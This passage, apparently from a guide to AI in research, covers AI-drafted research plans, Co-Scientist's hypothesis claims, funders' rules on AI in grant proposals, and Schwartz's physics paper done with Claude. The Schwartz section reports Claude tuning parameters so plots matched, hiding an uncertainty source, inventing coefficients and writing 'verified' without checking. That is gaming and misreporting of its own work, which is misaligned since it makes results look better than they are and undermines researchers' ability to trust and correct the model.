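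The human reviewers gave the AI plans their lowest score, 3.24, for feasibility. They noticed round-number timelines and irrelevant methods or tools. The human plans scored only slightly higher for feasibility, at 3.31. A good way to check a timeline is to compare each step with how long a similar step took in the group's last project.

Unsuitable methods are harder to spot, because a long list of respectable techniques can look thorough. For each step, the researcher can ask what it uses from the previous step and which result would show that the hypothesis is wrong. A step that uses nothing from earlier steps and couldn't change the conclusion is probably unnecessary. The researcher also needs to check that any dataset the model names suits the project, since a real sky survey may be too shallow to detect the galaxies being studied.

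### Letting a model judge the plan

A researcher with several plans may want a model to choose between them. In this study, the choice would have depended heavily on whether a person or an AI wrote each plan. Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans above the physicist's in all eight projects, including the five where the human reviewers preferred the physicist's.

Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because Claude and ChatGPT both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. Having an AI reviewer score the plans before guessing their authors also made no real difference. The two main AI reviewers correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each of the 32 plans, while the human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the AI plans and still scored them half a point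 higher than the human plans.

The AI reviewers' preference for AI plans was strongest, at 1.1–1.2 points, for clarity and for the planning of tools and resources, where a neat structure and a full list of software can earn marks. It was about 0.6–0.75 points for methods and feasibility.

Hell and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, which assumes that the human reviewers were right, but nobody carried out the plans to check. The rubric rewards clear phases and precise lists of tools, so the AI reviewers may partly have been applying it more literally. But they also disagreed with the human reviewers about which model planned best. The human reviewers put DeepSeek first and ChatGPT last, while both AI reviewers put ChatGPT first and Claude last. A researcher shouldn't rely on a model's score to choose between an AI plan and a human one, and perhaps not between two AI plans either.

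It is probably more useful to ask the model for specific faults, such as a step that depends on data the group won't have yet, because a person can check whether the fault is real. Models may help less in judging whether an idea is new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers, compared with expert reviews, focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

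The planning study has several limits. The four human reviewers were also authors of the paper, so they knew what it was testing, and they sometimes recognised a human plan by a reference that pointed to a particular institute. The plans were also very short, and a full project may need far more detail, like the 102-task plan that the physicist Matthew Schwartz used with Claude. Someone who spends an hour correcting a model's draft will probably end up with a better plan than a single prompt produced. The ideas all came from people, so the study doesn't show whether a model would have had good ones.

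### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of agents built on the company's Gemini models. The researcher describes a problem in ordinary language and can add background papers or private documents. Some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, and others check these for errors and for earlier work that already contains the idea.

The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. A model compares two at a time, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and the winner gains rating points, as in chess. Other agents combine or rewrite the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls this cycle "generate, debate, evolve".

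A high rank means only that language models picked a hypothesis over its rivals. A bias towards polished text could still distort the ranking, though a bias towards AI text over human text can't, because all the hypotheses are AI-written. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the project, warns that one made-up claim deep inside a long output can invalidate all of it. Finding that claim can take a scientist with deep expertise. The article also describes how agents tuned for caution drift towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality go wrong more often.

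### Penadés and the borrowed tails

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns the spread of antibiotic resistance. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that fits only certain bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build heads of their own but no tails. According to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 bacterial species and can carry resistance genes. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial wanted to know how cf-PICIs spread so widely without tails.

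Their experiments showed that bacteria release the heads without tails, and that the heads then attach to loose tails from various phages. Each kind of tail gives the heads access to different bacteria.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and Costa recount how they came to test Co-Scientist. Costa had first asked it about an unsolved problem in his own field. It returned five hypotheses, and he realised that testing even the top one would take many months. So Penadés suggested a question they could already answer, using a result they had kept secret because they wanted to patent it. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received only the research question, the introduction and the list of references. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, the first of which was that cf-PICIs attach to tails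 from different phages.

However, much of this answer was already in print. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues), published in January 2023 by Penadés's own group, reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only the tails from phages. Biologists had also known for many years that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Given these two facts and the question of how cf-PICIs get into so many species, "they use different tails" is a fairly natural guess. The reference list very probably included the 2023 paper, whose title alone states half of the answer. The introduction was also written by people who knew the answer, so it may have emphasised the relevant facts.

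Penadés doesn't really dispute this. He said on the podcast that "everything was there", and that this made it a perfect test case. But he replies that he and his colleagues had the same facts for years and missed the connection, because they assumed that any particle leaving a bacterium already had both a head and a tail. He also said that other AI systems failed when the team gave them the same input. The 2023 paper also didn't contain the main discovery, that cf-PICIs use tails from phages of unrelated species, which lets them cross from one bacterial species to another (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025).

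Co-Scientist seems to have made a real but short inference. It didn't work out the mechanism, and its hypothesis didn't include the idea that the heads leave the cell without tails, which had taken the team so long to see. When the team asked how the particles would form, it gave an answer that Penadés called "crap". But it did suggest looking at the two proteins that connect head and tail, which turned out to be important. It also proposed that cf-PICIs might move by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another, and the lab has started to investigate this.

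Google DeepMind writes that having the insight at the start would have saved the team years. I doubt it would have saved most of the decade they spent on the problem. The 2023 paper didn't exist for most of that time, so the system couldn't have found the most important fact in the literature. The team would also have had five hypotheses to test, without knowing that the first was correct. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was more of a showcase.

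### Peltz and the drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz of Stanford asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Nobody had answered that question, which makes his case a better test. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three, and he tested them on human liver cells in the laboratory. Neither of Peltz's picks had any benefit. Two of Co-Scientist's picks blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. One of these, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

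This is encouraging, but five drugs are very few. Suppose that two of the five were going to work and that Co-Scientist was no better at picking than Peltz. The chance that both would be among its three picks is

(3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 30%

The comparison also involved only one expert. The result was in liver cells, and Nature Asia notes that such drugs would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials before they could be used as treatments.

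Peltz also supplied more of the idea than some accounts suggest. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, he says he used a single, carefully prepared prompt. It named the experimental method, which used small lab-grown models of the liver, and asked about epigenomic effects, meaning changes in how cells switch genes on and off. The prompt had therefore already pointed towards drugs that reshape gene activity, although Google DeepMind describes Co-Scientist as pointing towards them. The system's contribution was to find promising candidates among those drugs. Only a handful of papers linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis, and a person could easily have missed them.

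Peltz's prompt is a good example for others. He chose an area he knew well and a test he could run in his own laboratory, so he could find out whether the suggestions worked. He adds that it is usually important to go back and forth with the AI to define the question better.

### What happens when someone carries out the idea

A larger experiment than Peltz's, which covered five drugs, compared research ideas before and after people carried them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated ideas for research on language models as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from that study without revealing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

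The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing who had come up with the ideas. The table compares the experts' scores, from 1 to 10, with the scores for the same ideas before anyone had tried them.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
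|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution, but lower on every measure afterward. The firmest result is that their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. It is less clear whether they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas did significantly better after execution on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and if each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is significant.

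The AI ideas' scores fell partly because reviewers could see more after the projects were carried out. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether they had, and they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poor choices of metric. The human ideas went through the same stricter review, and their scores fell little except for the overall score, so the early ratings had evidently been too generous to the AI ideas in particular.

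Feasibility explains a little of the fall. Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, proposed having people evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of these ideas called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. A reviewer later criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

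The size of the fall may not carry over to newer systems or other fields, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and the ideas were all about prompting language models. The problem with early ratings probably applies more widely. Scores before execution only weakly predicted scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting even tended to score lower on excitement once someone had tried them. The tie between human and AI plans in the physics study could also disappear if people carried out the plans, although in that study the ideas were identical and only the plans differed.

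For a researcher choosing between AI-generated ideas, a small pilot experiment is therefore more useful than another round of ratings. The best assumption to test first is the one that would make the project fail if it were false. In Si and colleagues' study, that would often have meant comparing the new prompt with a simple one on a few dozen examples before building the rest. Where even a pilot takes months, as in much of biology, generating more hypotheses mostly adds to the backlog of untested ones.

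## Writing a grant proposal with a model

Most research plans need funding, so the next document is often a grant proposal. It usually contains a few aims, a review of the background, the methods, a budget and various forms, and a model can draft all of them. But by submitting it, applicants vouch that the ideas are their own and that they can do the work, so they have to follow the funder's rules on AI as well as check the text.

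### Each part of the proposal

| Part | What a model can do | What the applicant supplies and checks | What to keep out of a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Sharpen the wording, raise objections | The idea, and evidence that it is new | Partners' unpublished ideas and results |
| Background | Find and summarise papers | That each paper exists and supports its sentence | Manuscripts and proposals seen as a reviewer |
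| Methods | Turn notes into steps, look for gaps | Pilot data, equipment, sample sizes, realistic times | Patient records and other confidential data |
| Budget | Sort costs into the funder's categories, draft the justification | Real salaries, quotes and overhead rates | Colleagues' pay, suppliers' confidential prices |
| Compliance check | Compare the draft with the rules of the call | The current rules, and a second check by the research office | CVs, signed letters, personal details |
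| Editing | Correct the English, translate, cut to length | That no claim has changed | Anything above that is still in the draft |

Funders disagree most about using AI to develop a proposal's aims. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder, lets applicants use AI to generate ideas and develop hypotheses but expects them to be open about it (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is stricter. It announced in a policy notice that it wouldn't accept applications as original ideas if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections (NIH, 2025). An immunologist applying to NIH can lower her risk by writing the aims herself and only then asking a model what a sceptical reviewer would object to. Keeping dated drafts gives her something to show if questions come up after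 the award.

The main danger in the background section is the reference errors described earlier, which have more serious consequences here. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, who has served on a European Research Council (ERC) panel, found nonexistent sources in applications she reviewed, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. NIH (2026) warns that presenting such references as real could amount to fabricating data, which is research misconduct.

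To write the methods section, a model needs the details that the physicists' planning prompt left out, such as who will do the work and with what equipment. It can't supply real pilot results and may invent plausible numbers instead. If the draft mentions a pilot with 40 patients, someone has to check that against the group's records.

A budget with correct arithmetic can still be wrong if it uses a wrong figure. Suppose a model budgets for a postdoc at $70,000 a year for three years and adds 50% for overheads, the university's charge for buildings and administration. The total is $315,000. If the university charges 60%, the project needs $336,000, and the applicant has asked for $21,000 too little.

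Compliance checks go wrong when a model relies on old rules. Until recently, researchers could apply for an ERC Starting Grant from two to seven years after their doctorate. For the call that closed in October 2026, the ERC extended this to anyone up to ten years after their doctorate, as ERR News reported. A model answering from its training data could easily classify an eligible researcher as ineligible. The applicant should give the model the text of the current call and ask it to quote the rule behind each point. A word processor checks the page limit more reliably than a model does.

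Editing is the least controversial use. UKRI counts translating, improving the English and cutting text to length as minimal use, which applicants needn't declare. The applicant still has to compare the edited text with the original, because a model can change what the project promises, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces".

### Keeping proposals confidential

Applicants can choose whether to give a chatbot their own ideas, but much of a proposal belongs to other people. UKRI forbids applicants to enter anyone else's sensitive or personal data into a generative AI tool without that person's formal consent, and warns that these tools don't guarantee confidentiality. A collaborator's unpublished result or a company's plans may be covered by a separate agreement, and a researcher who hopes to patent something should ask the university before uploading it.

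A university's own AI system may be safer, depending on its contract with the provider. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) requires that the provider not store the text or train models on it, and that no unauthorised person have access to it. The ERC wrote these conditions for reviewers, but applicants can ask their university whether its system meets them.

Someone who read a successful proposal as a reviewer may not use it as a template, however secure the AI system. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) explains in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) that it treats anything uploaded to AI tools outside its firewall as entering the public domain.

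### The rules in late 2026

The four funders' main rules are:

| Funder | Applicants' use of AI | Declaring it | Reviewers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited help only; no section that AI substantially developed | NIH advises applicants to describe their use | None for writing critiques |
| NSF | Allowed; applicants answer for accuracy and authenticity | Encouraged | No proposal content in unapproved tools |
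| UKRI | Allowed, but no section generated without human involvement | Expected for substantive use | Only to refine the language of a review |
| ERC | Allowed; applicants take full and sole responsibility | No separate declaration rule in its position statement | Only to polish language or look up a topic |

The ERC's rule for applicants comes from its published position (ERC, 2023), which it last updated in March 2026. Some other funders ask for more. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare their use of AI, with some exceptions.

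NIH also limits each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year, excluding training and conference grants. NIH introduced the limit with its AI rule in September 2025, after finding that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. But according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six in 2024. The limit prevents mass submission by a few people, but not the increase in applications when thousands of people each submit two instead of one.

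The bar on AI-developed applications is harder to enforce. NIH uses software to detect AI text, and if it finds any after an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. Its notice gives no threshold for "substantially developed". NIH's May 2026 reminder mentions occasional problems with AI but doesn't say how many applications were rejected or penalties imposed. Universities do some of the enforcement. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, requires the university's investigators to certify that the ideas are their own and that AI didn't substantially develop the application.

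Detection software also can't show where a proposal's ideas came from, which is what NIH cares about. The text will look AI-generated if a scientist writes a proposal herself and has a model rewrite it for style, even though the ideas are hers. But the software will find nothing if she takes her central idea from a model and writes it up in her own words.

UKRI avoids this problem by telling reviewers not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, and it promises that declaring AI use won't affect the assessment. It still punishes misconduct and can indefinitely bar someone from applying.

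Reviewers face tighter restrictions. The ERC requires them to keep proposals confidential and not to delegate the evaluation. Running a model on the reviewer's own computer solves only the confidentiality problem. The reviewer still may not ask it to judge a proposal's novelty, draft the review, look for points the review has missed or summarise the proposal as a substitute for reading it.

It is unclear how well reviewers follow such rules. Digital Watch's *European ombudsman opens probe into AI use in EU funding reviews* describes an inquiry that began when a Polish company alleged that outside experts had used AI to assess its application to another EU programme. The ombudsman found no grounds to reopen the company's case but is examining the safeguards.

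### Measuring AI use from word patterns

Whether AI helps applicants win grants is hard to study because unsuccessful proposals are usually confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every NSF and NIH submission from two large US research universities, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They also analysed all publicly released awards, 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH. They worked from the abstracts of projects with start dates from 2021 to 2025.

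To estimate how much of an abstract AI had written or modified, Qian and colleagues first collected examples of human and AI writing. For each agency, they took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 summarize each one in bullet points, then expand those into a full abstract. The model's versions used words such as "crucial", "delve" and "intricate" more often than the originals, and plainer words such as "work" and "help" less often.

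The method treats any set of sentences as a mixture. If α is the share that AI has modified, the probability of seeing a particular sentence is

P(sentence) = (1 − α) · P(sentence, if human) + α · P(sentence, if AI)

Suppose, for example, that "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and an analyst finds it in 2% of the sentences in a new batch. If α is the share of the batch written by AI, then 0.01(1 − α) + 0.11α = 0.02, so α is 10%. Qian and colleagues used many words at once and chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable.

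Estimated AI use was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, in both submissions and awards. Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one with an α of around 10–15%. "High" AI use in this study is therefore equivalent to one or two sentences in a twelve-sentence abstract, far less than having a model write the whole proposal. Abstracts with a higher α also scored as harder to read on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, so applicants who use AI to make their text clearer should check that it has.

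The estimate of AI use in a single abstract is imprecise because abstracts are short. Such random errors would normally hide a real link between AI use and success rather than create a false one.

### Measuring how unusual a proposal is

Semantic distinctiveness means how far a proposal's text lies in meaning from work the same agency recently funded. Qian and colleagues measured it with SPECTER2, a model that turns a scientific text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the distance is

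distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers averaged each abstract's distance from everything the agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 to 100. A high percentile means that the agency has recently funded little like it.

They then had to separate AI use from everything else that differs between scientists. A large laboratory with a professional grants office may use more AI and also win more grants, and a simple comparison would credit the AI with the office's work. So their regression gives every investigator a separate baseline:

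outcome = β · α + δ · log(funding) + year + field + investigator

The coefficient β then measures whether the same person's proposals do better or worse when they contain more signs of AI. People who have only one proposal or always use AI to the same degree don't contribute to this comparison. At the two universities, about half of the NSF applicants and 60% of the NIH applicants had more than one proposal, and they accounted for at least 80% of the proposals.

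### What went with more AI use

The table compares low AI use (the 25th percentile) with high AI use (the 75th).

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | No significant link | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from the grant so far | No significant link | About 5% more |
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentiles lower | About 4 percentiles lower |

The increase in papers at NIH is small. If a grant would otherwise have led to four papers in this period, 5% more means one additional paper for every five such grants. The number of highly cited papers did not rise significantly, whether the cut-off was the top 5% or the top 1% of their field. But the study followed these grants for only one or two years, which is very little time for a paper to appear and collect citations, and highly cited papers are so rare that a 5% rise would be hard to detect.

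Distinctiveness also fell with AI use among the confidential submissions to both agencies, so the pattern was there before reviewers chose which proposals to fund. Qian and colleagues also tested whether AI simply makes abstracts sound alike and SPECTER2 picks up the similar wording. They used the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, changing the language a great deal but supposedly keeping the science. If wording were responsible, the rewritten abstracts should have been closer than the originals to the grants funded in 2020, but on average the distance hardly changed.

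The proposals with more AI use therefore seem to differ in substance, but AI may not have caused the difference, because scientists choose when to use it. A scientist may write a bold proposal entirely by herself and then use ChatGPT for a routine follow-up project the next month. The follow-up would be less distinctive, easier to carry out and perhaps more likely to win NIH funding, even if ChatGPT only corrected the grammar. Comparing investigators with themselves removes differences between people, but not these differences between one person's projects. Resubmissions that answer reviewers' earlier criticisms could cause the same problem, since the regression doesn't account for them.

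The distinctiveness result is also weaker because it depends on the choice of model. When the researchers rebuilt their detector using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instead of GPT-3.5, the link between AI use and distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suggest, plausibly, that GPT-3.5 matches what applicants were using in 2023.

The difference between the agencies remains unexplained. They fund different sciences, but that doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the difference persisted when Qian and colleagues compared only papers from biomedical and clinical grants. They speculate that NIH reviewers more strongly reward safe projects that will yield several papers, but they didn't test this. Establishing the effect of the AI itself would require an experiment that gave AI help to randomly chosen applicants.

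### One applicant's odds and everyone's odds

Suppose the link between AI use and funding at NIH is causal. If the agency can fund 20 of 100 proposals, an average applicant has a 20% chance, and moving from low to high AI use would raise it to 24%. Because the agency could still fund only 20 proposals, other applicants' chances would fall.

If 50 of the 100 applicants use AI heavily and keep a lead of four points, 22% of them succeed and 18% of the others do:

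50 × 22% + 50 × 18% = 11 + 9 = 20 grants

When all 100 applicants use AI heavily, there are still 20 grants, so everyone's chance is back to 20%. Each applicant has a reason to use AI even though the applicants as a group can't win any more money with it.

Applicants may well end up worse off, because the number of proposals is growing. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. If a funder that awards 20 grants receives 157 proposals instead of 100, its success rate falls from 20% to 12.7%.

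The ERC's latest Starting Grant call, an extreme case, drew 7,710 proposals, 60.4% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. ERR News reports that about 373 grants are expected, a success rate of under 5%. The previous call funded 421 of 4,807 proposals, or nearly 9%. The budget also shrank, but funding 421 proposals again would raise the new rate to only 5.5%.

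Nobody has established how much of this growth is due to AI. The ERC had just widened eligibility for Starting Grants, which may also have increased applications. Its January 2026 call for mid-career researchers drew 2% fewer proposals than the year before, but 32% more than in 2024. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years. That period began well before ChatGPT was released.

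Moora thinks AI is a major cause, and estimated that 60% of what she had read was AI-generated. But she based this estimate on how dull and unoriginal the material was, and people also wrote dull proposals before 2022. AERG, an association of ERC grant holders, asked the ERC to share what it knew about the reasons in a May 2026 statement, *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals*.

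Evidence on the time saved is even thinner. The nearest figure is probably the multiplier of 1.35 for research administration in OpenAI's survey, which may not cover proposals at all. It is possible, though, to work out how much time AI would have to save. The hours an applicant spends per grant won are

hours per grant = hours per proposal / success rate

At 100 hours per proposal and a 20% success rate, applicants spend 500 hours writing for each grant awarded. If applications rise by 57% and the number of grants stays the same, the success rate falls to 12.7%. AI would then have to cut the time per proposal by 36%, to 64 hours, just to keep the writing time per grant at 500 hours. Reviewers would still have 57% more proposals to read.

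Agents could make this much worse. Geraint Rees of University College London told Times Higher Education that the cost of producing one more application falls to zero when an agent can write and submit it (*New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*).

### The range of ideas that get funded

If AI use makes proposals more conventional, funders could support a narrower range of research. Qian and colleagues' percentiles can't measure any such narrowing, because they rank each proposal against others from the same year. The average proposal would stay near the 50th percentile even if all proposals had moved closer to last year's awards. The link between AI use and conventionality also held for raw distances, but that result still compares proposals with each other and doesn't track the whole portfolio over time.

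Proposals with more AI use differed no more from the same investigator's earlier proposals than those with less AI use did. Scientists seem to have stayed in their own areas but proposed work that looked more like what the agency already funds. A sensible precaution for an applicant is to search the funder's public awards for similar abstracts and write down, without a model, what the new project would do differently.

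Funders' reactions to AI could also narrow the range of research they support. When anyone can produce polished prose, review panels learn less from it and may rely more on pilot data and past success. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, object that these partly reflect who received money before. They cite a 2018 Dutch study of young researchers who scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, and the study didn't attribute this advantage to better research done with the first grant.

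Funders can also interview applicants to find out whether they understand their own proposals. UKRI plans to do this for higher-risk awards under measures that began in October 2026, and it forbids applicants to use generative AI during an interview. But interviews take too much time to replace the first round of sorting.

Some funders are therefore considering AI for that first round. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six small or mid-sized open models score 2,267 recent UK proposals and compared their rankings with those of the original reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model averaged 0.19 with individual reviewers, who averaged only 0.24 with one another. With members of the final panels it averaged 0.14, far below the panellists' 0.38 among themselves. Such a model could perhaps stand in for one reviewer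 in the early stages, but nearly matching the reviewers' agreement with one another is a low standard, because they agree so little.

AI screening could also favour AI-written proposals, if the AI reviewers' preference for AI-written research plans carries over. Moora fears that AI screening would favour familiar ideas, since a model can only evaluate what it was trained on.

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a cybersecurity call in which a network of academics used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them. Three months earlier, UKRI had signed the Research Funders Policy Group's revised *Funders joint statement*, in which the UK's main funders said they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions. UKRI's own, more cautious trial will run AI on past applications and compare the results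 with the human decisions.

The Estonian Research Council mentions a lottery among good proposals that reviewers can't separate on merit, which would at least give no advantage to the most polished text. Trattner and LaRosa would rather help unusual projects get started, through small preparation grants for questions that nobody can yet back with pilot data, such as how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language with no dataset.

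## Handing over a whole study, with and without supervision

Some researchers now also delegate carrying out a project once it has been planned and funded. In one experiment, a physicist had Claude do a single calculation and checked every step. In another, two researchers gave large groups of agents a topic and let them work unsupervised.

### A physics paper in two weeks

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a research project and write the paper. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, though much of it describes the model's mistakes.

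The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide at high energy. Physicists have measured its distribution, or how often each value occurs, very precisely. They also predict the distribution from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The theory is too hard to solve exactly, so they use approximations. The distribution has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations give nonsensical results. The usual remedy is resummation, which adds up the terms that cause the problem from every order of the approximation instead of only the first few. Schwartz wanted a resummed prediction for the shoulder.

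He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He compares it to a project for a second-year graduate student. When he described the whole paper in a single prompt, all the leading models failed.

He then tried to coach Claude through it under strict rules. He could give only written instructions and couldn't edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in calculations from other models.

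Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan. Schwartz had the models merge their plans, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked in Claude Code and wrote a summary file for each task, so it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in one conversation. A first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and left the numerical work for later. Even this pass needed supervision, because Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

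By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional and its predictions agreed with a simulation, but Schwartz had not yet read it carefully.

### What was wrong with the draft

| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes | Schwartz told Claude to compare the draft with the task files one by one |
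| Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match | Schwartz questioned a term, ln 3, that seemed off |
| The uncertainty band left out one source of uncertainty, and Claude had smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good |
| Documents meant to verify a formula contained invented coefficients | Schwartz saw that the coefficients weren't in the paper |
| The draft asserted, without deriving it, how faint extra radiation changes the C-parameter | The set-up looked wrong to Schwartz, who had Claude start again from scratch |
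| The code used a simplified formula that didn't fit this problem | Hours of debugging |
| The central formula was wrong | Hours of checking by Schwartz |

The uncertainty band was supposed to show how far the prediction moves when a physicist varies three of its ingredients. Claude judged the variations of one ingredient too large and dropped them, then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The plot therefore made the prediction look more certain than it was.

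The most damaging error was in the central formula, which splits the prediction into pieces that a physicist can calculate separately. Every later result in the paper depended on it. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked so natural that Schwartz didn't notice the problem right away, and he then needed hours to confirm where it was. Claude fixed it after a single prompt that told it which part was wrong and to derive that part from first principles.

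### Why asking Claude to double-check failed

After a few days of corrections, Claude found no more mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them, though the central formula was still wrong and the misleading uncertainty band had not yet appeared. Schwartz reports that Claude would write "verified" without checking and tended to stop looking once it had found one error. When he pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. Repeating the request until Claude found nothing new turned up more errors but did not show that the work was right.

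Schwartz got better results by naming a test that the calculation could fail. For example, the prediction shouldn't depend on certain arbitrary scales that a physicist chooses along the way, and the new formula has to reproduce the standard approximation wherever that approximation is valid. These checks are routine in the field, and each one exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude hadn't known which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude took about five minutes to do it. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks for each.

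Schwartz also had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, and gave the result to GPT and Gemini. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral, from the part on faint radiation. When all three agreed, the result was usually right, but Schwartz checked the calculations himself and found a few cases where all three had missed terms. None of them correctly applied a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result, perhaps because they had learned the same textbook habits. If so, a fourth model might have made the same mistake.

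Getting the results right took about a week. The whole project went through more than 110 drafts, and the paper came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz believes Claude made him ten times faster, a figure that depends on his own estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. He considers the paper a valuable contribution to the field, with a new formula of a kind physicists rarely find. Without someone who could have done the calculation, the project would probably still have produced a paper, but with the wrong formula.

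### A topic and an instruction to keep going

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, did almost the opposite. They work at Purdue University, and their own field is optimization, the mathematics of finding the best of many possible choices. Their procedure has three parts:

1. Describe the scope. The narrowest was one topic in quantum computing, and the widest was a whole branch of optimization.
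2. Provide papers, software and computers, with permission to find or install more. The agents usually built the collection of papers themselves.
3. Tell the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions and not to stop. A fresh agent with no memory of the work has to review every result, and the agents have to correct any error it finds.

The two researchers decided when the agents should write papers or formal proofs, and they picked paper topics from lists the agents had made. They supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

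Most of the runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both current in September 2026, and the earliest used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from one company often checked work by models from the other. Everything ran on one machine with four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. At the companies' metered prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

In a few weeks, thousands of agents produced enough material for 45 papers:

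| Field | Potential papers | Of these, complete drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization with whole-number choices | 22 | 14 |
| Quantum methods for optimization | 15 | 5 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 |
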